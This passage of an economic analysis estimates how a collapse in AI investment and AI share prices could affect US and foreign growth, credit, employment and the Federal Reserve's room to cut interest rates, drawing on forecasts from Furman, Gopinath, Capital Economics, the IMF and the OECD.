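Furman's estimate is the most transparent. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996 for forecasts and policy analysis. He first measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015 to 2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Imports made up about 1 percentage point of that, leaving about 0.3 points for American producers. He then ran the model with and without the extra spending, letting the central bank respond to output and inflation in its usual way.

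The building boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. When Furman added the rise in AI share prices, the effects grew to 0.6 percent and 0.3 points.

Furman also estimated that if AI investment levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, it will have raised GDP by about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028, compared with 0.7 percent if it keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year. Levelling off instead of growing would therefore lower GDP by only about a quarter of a percent over two years.

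The model works in much the same way in reverse. If the construction boom ended and the AI share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which Furman describes as "nothing resembling a recession". He stresses that this is only one model. His scenario also removes only the share gains attributed to AI, so households would lose more in a crash that took other shares down too, as in 2001 and 2002.

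Neil Shearing, group chief economist at the London research firm Capital Economics, reached a similar view. He estimated that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). That is close to the investment part of the worked example. His colleague Stephen Brown pointed out that data centers take years to build, so work would continue after companies stopped planning new ones, and that technology companies had hired few people they could lay off. Brown's forecast depends on businesses and households continuing to want AI services. If that demand disappeared, developers would have less reason to finish the data centers they had started.

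*Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reported Capital Economics' forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2027 about 17 percent below its October peak, with AI investment slowing in 2027 and shrinking in 2028. On $55 trillion of shares, a 17 percent fall is a loss of a little over $9 trillion, which would cut consumption by around $250 billion. Capital Economics' forecast for shares therefore implies a bigger loss of demand than the 0.3 points from lower investment.

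Chinn, too, doubted that lower share prices alone would make GDP shrink, because consumption had grown by 2.5 percent over the previous year. Large banks forecast American growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, according to *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. JPMorgan's economists expected a benign slowdown in AI spending, but warned that any worry about AI is magnified when growth has only one source. Bank of America's economists said a collapse in AI spending would reduce share prices, consumption and employment.

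### The more severe forecasts

Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund, published the best-known severe estimate in The Economist in October 2025. She calculated that a crash as deep as the dot-com one would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and more than $15 trillion of foreigners' wealth. By her estimate, the crash would lower consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, not counting any fall in investment.

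Gopinath's estimate is closer to the mild ones than it looks, because most of the gap between hers and Bivens's comes from the size of the crash each assumed. Her loss of 2 percent of American output was then about $600 billion, or 3 cents for each dollar of lost wealth. Bivens used 2 cents. He assumed that share prices fell from 40 times profits to 30 and that households lost $10 trillion, which would cut spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP. He thought the true figure might be smaller, since the fall could take more than a year and AI companies accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the market's rise since 2022.

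Krugman expects a painful recession partly because he thinks policymakers would probably do too little to prevent one. *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reported a warning from Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, of a "deep and painful" recession, with risks building beneath a strong economy. According to Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), the Wall Street Journal's survey of opinion in late November found that economists expected a "painful hit" but disagreed about its size. Many thought a large drop in AI investment could cripple growth even without a market crash. That is hard to accept given the import figures, unless lower AI investment also set off a wider fall in credit or confidence.

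International organizations have mostly published estimates for the world as a whole. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would take about 0.4 percentage points off world growth. In its October report on financial stability, the IMF warned that disappointing AI profits or investment could hurt assets tied to the industry. In early December the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put the combined effect of an AI sell-off and high energy prices at 0.7 points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). That scenario is not the OECD's main forecast, and some of the damage comes from energy prices.

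| Source | What happens | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | AI investment returns to trend and AI share gains vanish | US growth lower by 0.5 points, then 0.25 points |
| Capital Economics, in EconoTimes | AI investment pulls back | US growth lower by 0.3 points |
| Bivens | Households lose $10 trillion | US demand lower by 0.65% of GDP |
| Gopinath | Households lose $20 trillion | US growth lower by 2 points, before lower investment |
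| IMF | Moderate correction in AI shares, with tighter credit | World growth lower by 0.4 points |
| OECD, in AIAIAI.FYI | AI sell-off and high energy prices | World growth lower by 0.7 points, then 0.6 points |

### Credit and panic

In a discussion on November 12, Krugman, Furman and Jared Bernstein, who was President Biden's chief economic adviser, agreed that a bust would reduce demand mainly through lost wealth, and that much of the lost equipment spending would hurt Taiwan and Korea instead of the United States (Raw Story, *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown*, 2026). Furman said that falls in share prices rarely cause recessions by themselves. Bernstein worried that borrowing nobody can see clearly would make a bust worse. He said that heavy borrowing was not yet part of the boom when he first wrote about a possible bubble in October 2025 (transcript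 in Krugman, *bubbel trubbel*, 2026).

The formula leaves out tighter credit and fear, either of which could reduce demand as much as the wealth effect. American private investment outside the AI build-out is about 16 percent of GDP, or $5.4 trillion a year. If frightened lenders turned away enough borrowers to reduce it by 5 percent, spending would fall by $270 billion, the same as in the example of a $10 trillion loss on shares. Some companies that could still borrow easily might also cut back. Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) noted in November that falling shares could be a drag on business investment as well. If households feared for their jobs and saved an extra 1 percent of what they normally spend, spending would fall by another $225 billion.

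Adding both to the basic example raises the first-round loss from 1.1 to about 2.6 percent of GDP. With a multiplier of 1.5, the total would be nearly 4 percent, enough for a serious recession. Furman's simulation could not produce such an outcome because people in it form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so they don't rush to withdraw money or stop buying cars in response to alarming news.

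Experts disagree about whether the way AI companies finance one another makes a credit squeeze more likely. For example, a chip maker may invest in an AI lab that uses the money to buy its chips. In Chicago Booth Review's poll of finance professors, *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Darrell Duffie of Stanford says he thinks such links make the industry more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT disagrees, arguing that when chip suppliers lend to their customers, more of the risk stays inside the industry and out of banks and pension funds.

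Parker is probably right about banks. But if a supplier absorbs a loss, its shareholders become poorer, so the damage shows up in W instead of in bank failures. Pension funds and households own those shares, so they are not fully protected.

Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. He noted that telephone equipment makers had also financed their customers in 1999, but said Nvidia's lending was small compared with its cash flow. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has since counted about $700 billion of corporate commitments at Nvidia alone. Some of those may be ordinary purchases from suppliers, so the figure does not prove Harvey wrong, but it makes his comparison less reassuring.

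The mild forecasts are more convincing for a fall in AI investment, where the evidence on imports is good. For a crash on the scale of 2000 to 2002, Gopinath's figure is a better guide than Furman's. No one has a reliable way to estimate the probability of panic. A deep recession would take a very large fall in share prices, a credit squeeze, or both. Lower spending on data centers would not be enough to cause one.

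### Losses abroad

Asian supplier economies would lose a much larger share of their output than the United States. In the basic example, the $250 billion cut in AI spending includes $150 billion of imports. If half of those imports would have come from Taiwan, and half of their value is Taiwanese work, with the rest being parts from elsewhere, Taiwan would lose about $38 billion of income. That is nearly 4 percent of its roughly $1 trillion annual output, compared with a 0.3 percent loss for the United States from the same cut. Korea, which makes most of the memory chips, has a larger economy and would probably lose a smaller share.

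Shearing also sees Taiwan and Korea as the most exposed. He contrasts this with the dot-com boom, when American factories made more of the equipment. Because much of it is now imported, some of the job losses would fall on Asian workers instead of American ones. A slump in Taiwan and Korea would reduce their purchases from the United States, but the effect would be small compared with that of a fall in American share wealth.

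The direct effect of share losses on European households' spending looks tiny. A 40 percent fall in the €440 billion of American technology shares that Andersson and colleagues counted would cost households €176 billion. If they cut spending by 3 cents for each euro lost, spending would drop by about €5 billion, or 0.03 percent of the euro area's output.

The indirect effects could be larger. Baudino, Bosio and colleagues (2026) report in *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* that euro-area holdings of American shares of every kind quadrupled in a decade, while total shareholdings only doubled. About 70 percent of the increase in American holdings came from rising prices, so many investors have become more exposed without buying anything. Money also flows in and out of American technology funds more abruptly than broader funds. Forced selling by these funds could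 lower the prices of European shares and bonds and raise European firms' borrowing costs.

Gopinath's figure for foreign owners' losses, $15 trillion, is about 20 percent of the yearly output of the rest of the world. If those owners also spent 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, demand abroad would fall by about 0.5 percent of that output. This is an upper estimate. The fall would probably be smaller, because many of the owners are pension funds, governments and wealthy people who adjust their spending slowly.

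### Would a recession speed up automation?

Furman told Krugman and Bernstein that his deepest fear was a recession in which companies replaced workers with AI and never rehired them. Rosalsky (2026) wrote in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* that research on earlier recessions makes this outcome plausible.

A slump gives a company reasons to reorganize. Stopping work in an office for a month to install a new system costs less when orders are few. Managers who have to lay people off anyway can cut the jobs that software does most easily. When customers return, the company may no longer need those workers.

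*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, found that since the 1980s nearly all the decline in American routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly-line work, happened in or around recessions. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared job advertisements across American cities after the recession that began in 2007. Employers in the worst-hit cities raised education and skill requirements more, kept them higher for years, and invested more in computers.

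International evidence gives less support to the idea that technology causes jobless recoveries. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, examined 71 recessions in 17 rich countries. It found that in recent decades employment had not recovered more slowly in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. Other rich countries used much the same technology as the United States, so something else may have caused the American jobless recoveries.

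There was little sign of large AI job losses before the sell-off. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work finished in June, describes the effects on the labor market as small and mixed. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. David Mericle of Goldman Sachs did not expect a larger effect before 2028, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported. A company that has barely begun to use AI would struggle to replace many people with it during a short recession, although models have improved quickly since June.

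Whether firms replaced more workers with AI would depend largely on what caused the bust. If companies had built too many data centers for a technology that worked well, computing prices would fall and automation would become cheaper just as firms were looking for savings. If AI had worked less well than customers expected, they would have less reason to replace people with it.

Extra automation would reduce demand further, but only modestly unless it was widespread. If a million more people who had each earned $60,000 a year stayed out of work for a year, they would lose $60 billion of income. If benefits and savings let them keep up half of their former spending, demand would fall by $30 billion, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP. Most of the harm would be to the workers themselves. Over time, higher output per worker would raise profits, but shareholders spend less of an extra dollar than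 people who live on their wages.

### When economists expect a downturn

In a survey by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, completed at the end of November, economists most often said the next American recession would begin in 2029 or later. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that they thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause. Chinn added that such a collapse might be hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500's value, depending on how they are defined.

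A later bust could be larger, because the hyperscalers plan to raise their capital spending by $500 billion above its 2026 level, according to Chinn. If the four largest companies halved their planned 2026 spending of about $740 billion, they would cut $370 billion. American producers would lose about $150 billion of that, assuming 60 percent of the spending goes to imports. If the companies first added the $500 billion and then halved the total, American producers would lose about $250 billion.

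## How far central banks could cushion an AI bust

The Federal Reserve cut its policy rate by 5.5 percentage points after the dot-com boom. It could not have cut that much in December 2026, when the rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent, and it was still raising the rate. Morningstar's *Fed's Williams Says Still Work to Do* (2026) reported that the Fed had raised it by a quarter of a point in September and left it unchanged in October. Investors were nearly certain of another quarter-point increase on December 9. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 5 percent.

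The increases are a response to inflation. The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent annual inflation, as measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), an official measure of what households pay. In October that index was 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 3.3 percent, the highest in three years, according to official figures in Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

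Press reports give other numbers, partly because many use the consumer price index instead. That index rose 0.4 percent in October, but it has no annual rate for the month. Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, explains that the 2025 government shutdown interrupted price collection, so there was no figure from the previous October for comparison.

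The job market is harder to read. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The job counts come from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and the two often disagree for a month or two.

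Slow labor force growth may also be part of the explanation. If a labor force of 170 million grows by 0.2 percent a year, fewer than 30,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment steady. Athreya (2026), the New York Fed's research director, called the uncertainty about the new normal for labor force growth "considerable" in the presentation *The U.S. Economy*. Economists found the November report confusing but still expected a rate increase, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

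### Why rates were rising while AI shares fell

In a speech on November 23, John Williams, president of the New York Fed and vice chair of the committee that sets the policy rate, blamed inflation on three things. Tariffs had made imports more expensive, though he thought that effect was fading. War in the Middle East had disrupted shipping and raised energy prices. And AI companies wanted more chips and other equipment than suppliers could make. *Work to Do* (Sahm 2026) quotes much of his explanation.

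An AI bust would remove only the last of these. Williams told Reuters in July that AI was "not a big driver of inflation right now". So a collapse in chip orders would not by itself bring inflation back to 2 percent, especially while oil cost more than $90 a barrel.

Williams also described a "two-track economy". AI investment is strong and rising share prices support spending by wealthier households, while home building and construction unrelated to AI are weak. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of output since 2018, because housing and other construction have shrunk as AI investment has grown.

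Higher interest rates mostly hurt the weaker part of the economy, outside AI. The five largest AI spenders had sold about $300 billion of bonds in 2026 by early November. An extra quarter-point of interest on that debt would come to $750 million a year, or about a thousandth of the four largest hyperscalers' capital spending. For a home buyer, the same quarter-point can determine whether the bank approves the loan. Rate increases could still slow AI construction by lowering share prices or discouraging lenders from funding weaker companies. Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, warns that the increases might remove one of the economy's main sources of growth.

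Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, sees the interest rate increases as insurance. Williams expects inflation to slow to just above 2 percent in 2027 while the economy grows by 2.75 percent and unemployment stays near 4 percent. If he expected higher rates to bring inflation down, his forecast would include a slowdown. He wants to stop temporary price rises from becoming permanent, and he accepts that "monetary policy cannot move ships or reopen pipelines and refineries".

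*How Should the Federal Reserve Deal With the AI Bubble?* (Kuttner 2026) set out the arguments for and against raising rates before the September increase. Prices were still climbing, but workers' pay had fallen behind them for five months in a row, and most of the inflation came from a war that the Federal Reserve could not end. The case for raising rates has strengthened since then. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, and inflation has been above target for more than five years. The September increase is easier to defend than the one in August 1929, when consumer prices were flat.

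The November sell-off did not change Williams's mind. He said market volatility had not surprised him or made him less optimistic, and he would not rule out rate increases at consecutive meetings, according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams says inflation still too high, signals more rate hikes possible* (2026).

### Could home building take over?

Home building replaced much of the lost technology investment after 2001, and its weakness in 2026 leaves it room to grow. Some data center construction workers, such as electricians, could move directly into home building. According to the Minneapolis Fed article, data centers have driven up the cost of construction materials, so a bust should make houses cheaper to build.

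Americans spend roughly $1.2 trillion a year on home building. In the previous section's basic example, American producers lose $100 billion of AI orders, and home building would have to grow by about 8 percent to replace them. To also replace the $270 billion that households stop spending, it would have to grow by about 31 percent. It grew that much between 2000 and 2003, but that took three years and a steep fall in mortgage rates.

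American mortgage rates follow the ten-year Treasury yield more closely than the policy rate. In recent years they have typically been about two percentage points above the ten-year yield, which is the gap used in the table.

| Ten-year yield (%) | Mortgage rate (%) | Monthly payment on a $400,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | $2,661 |
| 4 | 6 | $2,398 |
| 3 | 5 | $2,147 |
| 2 | 4 | $1,910 |

Between the spring of 2000 and June 2003, the payment on a new mortgage of a given size fell by 28 percent. For it to fall by as much now, the ten-year yield would have to drop from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

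That is unlikely without a deep slump. Say investors expect the policy rate to average 4 percent over ten years and want an extra percentage point for tying up their money, so the ten-year yield is 5 percent. The Federal Reserve then cuts to 1 percent, and investors expect it to stay there for three years before returning to 3.5 percent. The expected average falls to 2.75 percent and the yield to 3.75 percent. Mortgage rates would be about 5.75 percent, and the monthly payment would be 12 percent lower, at $2,334.

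Long-term yields may not even fall that far. Between September 2024 and January 2025 the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a full point, but the ten-year yield rose from about 3.6 to 4.8 percent. Athreya's slides show that the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds has been increasing. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, refuses to say where he expects rates to go. "I'm not in the forward guidance business," he said in September (Roytburg 2026, *Stocks slide toward lowest level since July after Warsh's hawkish press conference*). Investors who doubt that a cut will last have little reason to accept lower yields on ten-year bonds.

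Cheaper mortgages would also free up less money for existing homeowners than in 2001 to 2003. Many of them fixed their rates below 4 percent in 2020 and 2021, so they would gain nothing by refinancing at 5.75 percent. People who have lost money on shares or fear for their jobs may not buy a house at any likely mortgage rate. Home building could plausibly replace the lost data center construction, but probably not the lost household spending as well.

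### Policy room in 2000 and 2026

Andersson and colleagues argue that policymakers in 2026 have "markedly less room" to cut interest rates or provide fiscal support than they had in the dot-com episode. They were writing mainly about the euro area, but American figures support their argument.

| United States | End of 2000 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate (%) | 6.5 | 3.75 to 4 |
| Core PCE inflation (%) | about 1.8 | 3.3 (October) |
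| Policy rate minus core inflation (points) | about 4.7 | about 0.6 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield (%) | about 5.1 | about 5 |
| Federal budget (% of GDP) | surplus of 2.3 | deficit of about 6 (fiscal 2025) |
| Federal debt held by investors (% of GDP) | about 35 | about 100 |

The Federal Reserve could cut its rate by about 3.75 percentage points before reaching the near-zero range it used in 2020, or by 4 points if it raised the rate on December 9. Estimates of how much rate cuts raise output vary widely. A middling assumption is that each one-point cut adds half a percent within two years, so a 3.75-point cut would add almost 2 percent. That would more than offset the 1.7 percent loss in the previous section's basic example, but it would offset only about half of the nearly 4 percent loss in the example with a credit squeeze.

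A central bank that raises rates in good times so that it can cut them later, as some people recommend, slows the economy first. If a quarter-point increase helped to set off the bust, the extra quarter-point of room to cut would do little to offset the damage.

The budget is in worse shape than in 2000, although the government could still borrow for a stimulus. A package of $370 billion, enough to replace the first-round loss in the basic example, would cost about $18.5 billion a year in interest at a yield of 5 percent. But investors already worried about the deficit might demand higher yields, which would hurt home building. Politics could also delay a stimulus, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and a bill would need both their votes and President Trump's signature.

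Inflation may limit the Federal Reserve sooner than the zero floor does. Taylor's formula from 1993 gives a policy rate of about 6 percent for core inflation of 3.3 percent and output at its normal level. Suppose that a bust lowers inflation to 2.5 percent and pushes output 1.5 percent below normal. The formula then gives

2 + 2.5 + 0.5 × (2.5 − 2) + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 4 percent

which is about where the rate already is. A central bank following the formula would not cut at all. The result depends on Taylor's assumption that the normal real rate is 2 percent. Federal Reserve officials have recently put it nearer 1 percent, which would allow a one-point cut.

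The main reply to pessimists is that a bust would itself bring inflation down. The best evidence is from 2008. Consumer prices rose 5.6 percent in the year to July 2008 and fell 2.1 percent in the following year, as the recession deepened and the price of oil collapsed. On September 16, the day after Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve kept its rate at 2 percent, partly because of inflation. By mid-December it had cut the rate almost to zero.

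Inflation can stop being an obstacle to rate cuts within months, but it took a worldwide financial crisis to make that happen, and a milder bust would lower inflation more slowly. The argument that a bust would itself remove the obstacle is therefore more convincing for a severe bust, in which the Federal Reserve would soon be free to cut rates as far as zero, than for a moderate one.

### Buying bonds

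When the policy rate is near zero, or when long-term yields don't move with it, a central bank can create money to buy long-term bonds. This raises their price and so lowers their yield. A bond that pays $5 a year forever yields 5 percent at a price of $100 and 4 percent at $125.

Such purchases would have more room to lower long-term rates than they did in the 2010s, because the ten-year yield is 5 percent rather than 2 or 3 percent. But the Federal Reserve would have to buy a very large amount of bonds. In a 2017 note, the Federal Reserve economists Brian Bonis, Jane Ihrig and Min Wei estimated that its bond holdings were keeping the ten-year yield about one point lower. By then it had added roughly $3.5 trillion of bonds since 2007, equal to almost a fifth of a year's output. Buying the same share of output now would take more than $6 trillion. The Federal Reserve already held about $6.7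 trillion in July, according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams doesn't expect sustained surge in energy prices* (2026), so it would have to nearly double its holdings.

Warsh wants those holdings to shrink. He could change his mind in an emergency, but buying bonds while inflation is above 3 percent would contradict the reason for raising rates. Small purchases may also do little. Kuttner called the Treasury's 2026 attempt to lower yields by buying some of its own bonds "laughably ineffective".

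Purchases of government bonds also help some borrowers much more than others. They lower borrowing costs for home buyers and sound companies, but a data center firm that has lost its main tenant would still struggle to find a lender.

### The belief in a Federal Reserve rescue

Many investors believe that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates whenever share prices fall far enough. They call this the "Fed put", after the put option, a contract that limits its owner's losses by letting them sell at a fixed price. Irwin (2026), in *The Fed and the wobbly market*, calls it "an article of faith in financial markets" and lists four times this century when financial turbulence led the Fed to ease policy or delay rate increases.

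| Year | Policy rate beforehand (%) | Core inflation (%) | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6.5 | about 2 | The S&P 500 fell another 42% by October 2002 |
| 2007 | 5.25 | about 2 | The S&P 500 fell another 55% by March 2009 |
| 2016 | 0.25 to 0.5 | about 1.5 | Shares recovered and there was no recession |
| 2019 | 2.25 to 2.5 | about 1.5 | Shares rose until the pandemic of 2020 |

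In *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that from the mid-1990s, falls in share prices between policy meetings predicted rate cuts better than most economic statistics did. A 10 percent fall was associated with a cut of about a third of a percentage point at the next meeting and more than one percentage point within a year. Rises in share prices had much less effect on policy.

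They also searched the meeting records for mentions of the stock market, to find out why officials cared about it. Officials mostly discussed share prices as an influence on household spending, through the wealth effect. When shares fell, the Federal Reserve's staff lowered their growth forecasts, and those lower forecasts accounted for much of the cuts. This suggests that officials were trying to protect the economy rather than shareholders, although shareholders could still count on the cuts.

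The belief accurately describes what the Federal Reserve usually did when inflation was low, but it is wrong if it means that rate cuts stop a crash. In 2001 and 2007, most of the losses came after the first cut, and the cuts helped the economy more than they helped people who bought shares that day.

The Federal Reserve has also declined to cushion a market fall when inflation was high. In 2022 it raised its rate by more than four percentage points while the S&P 500 fell 19 percent. The same may be happening on a smaller scale now. Based on the average response that Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found, a fall like November's would have pointed to a cut of about a third of a percentage point if it had lasted until the December meeting, but investors expected an increase. Tim Duy, an economist at SGH Macro Advisors quoted by Irwin, thought markets would have to do "considerably more severe"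 damage to prevent further increases in January and March.

If investors have paid more for AI shares because they expect a rescue, learning that none is coming would lower prices further. Nobody knows how much of the price reflects that expectation. The four episodes do not prove, though, that central banks would cut rates early in an AI bust.

### Lower prices from productivity and from weak demand

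Before he became chair, Warsh argued that AI could become a powerful disinflationary force, according to Schmedders (2026), in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*. If he is right, the Federal Reserve might be able to lower rates without waiting for a slump. The reasoning is that over long periods, and if profit margins stay the same,

inflation ≈ growth in wages − growth in output per worker

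If wages rise by 3.5 percent a year and output per worker rises by 1.5 percent, labor costs per item rise by 2 percent, and so do prices. If AI raises growth in output per worker to 3.5 percent, prices can stay flat while wages keep rising by 3.5 percent.

A slump can produce the same inflation rate. If demand collapses, wages and output per worker might each rise by only 1 percent, so prices would again stay flat. But workers' pay would buy only 1 percent more each year instead of 3.5 percent more, and many people would be out of work. A family with a fixed mortgage would find its payments easier to meet in the productivity case because its income would be growing quickly. In the slump it could lose that income, and Fisher's debt-deflation mechanism could begin.

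Wages and employment are thus better than prices for telling which of the two is happening. An AI bust might involve both, because a glut of data centers would make computing cheaper while laid-off workers and poorer shareholders would spend less.

So far the evidence does not favor Warsh's view. The Minneapolis Fed article found that disinflation from AI was possible but "not yet evident", while demand for data centers was already raising some prices. Higher productivity also does not necessarily justify lower interest rates. If companies expect large profits from AI, they want to borrow and invest more, which raises the rate needed to keep demand in line with what the economy can produce.

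Warsh has not based policy on his prediction. He supported the September rate increase and said that he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive. In a bust, his view could lead him to attribute slower inflation to AI and miss a fall in demand. He might also cut rates early because he expected AI to hold prices down, which would be the right policy even though his reasoning was wrong.

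### Three cases

The effect of a bust on output and prices depends heavily on when the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates and whether lenders stay healthy. The table gives rough figures for three cases. In the first two, a bust would reduce output by 1.7 percent if policy did not respond, as in the previous section's basic example. In the third, a credit squeeze and frightened households would raise that loss to 3.9 percent.

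Each one-point cut in the policy rate raises output by 0.5 percent, or by 0.25 percent if lenders are damaged. Inflation falls by a quarter of a point a year for each 1 percent that output is below normal. It also falls by one point over the two years as the effect of tariffs fades and energy prices fall, except in the delayed case, where energy stays expensive. The policy rate starts at 4 to 4.25 percent, assuming an increase on December 9.

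| Case | Rate cuts | Average shortfall in output over two years (%) | Core inflation after two years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cuts | 3 points, soon after the bust | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Cuts delayed by inflation | None in the first year, then 3 points | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Bust with credit losses | 4 points, soon after the bust | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates early if oil had become cheaper and core inflation was clearly falling when AI spending dropped. Mortgage rates would come down, and some builders and manufacturers would revive projects they had postponed. The economy would slow but might avoid a recession, and inflation would end up close to target. Most of the benefit would go to the United States, because lower American mortgage rates would not replace the orders lost by chip factories in Taiwan.

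If fighting in the Middle East kept energy expensive, inflation might lead officials to hold rates steady for a year while unemployment rose. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, says in the bank's article that AI raises the natural rate, the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. If the boom had raised that rate by half a point and the bust reversed the rise, leaving the policy rate unchanged would tighten policy as much as a half-point increase by the Federal Reserve.

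The likely result would be a painful recession with inflation still above 2 percent, rather than a deflationary bust. High inflation would delay interest rate cuts, but it would also keep prices far from falling. Central banks would eventually cut rates, but companies and home buyers take time to respond, so much of the benefit would arrive after the worst of the job losses.

If large AI borrowers defaulted and lenders pulled back, rate cuts alone would not be enough. The Federal Reserve would also have to lend to sound institutions facing runs, which it could do even if inflation were high. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed offered banks emergency loans, and twelve days after the failure it raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

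Central bank loans cannot make up for defaults, and they would reach private credit funds more slowly than banks. To lend outside its ordinary lending to banks, the Federal Reserve must by law get the Treasury secretary's approval and make its emergency programs broadly available rather than rescue a single firm.

Williams said in July that he was not very worried about AI borrowing, because most of the companies had high earnings and the debt was unlike that of the housing crisis. His description fits Microsoft well but not smaller data center firms, and he spoke before the autumn's heavy bond sales.

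Even in this case, inflation would still be about 0.9 percent after two years. If output stayed that far below normal, prices would begin to fall a little more than three years after the bust. If inflation responded twice as strongly to weak demand, prices would be falling within two years. The Federal Reserve would by then have no room left to cut interest rates, and each further drop in expected inflation would raise the real cost of borrowing. Governments would have to support demand by spending more or cutting taxes while their own debts were becoming harder to service.
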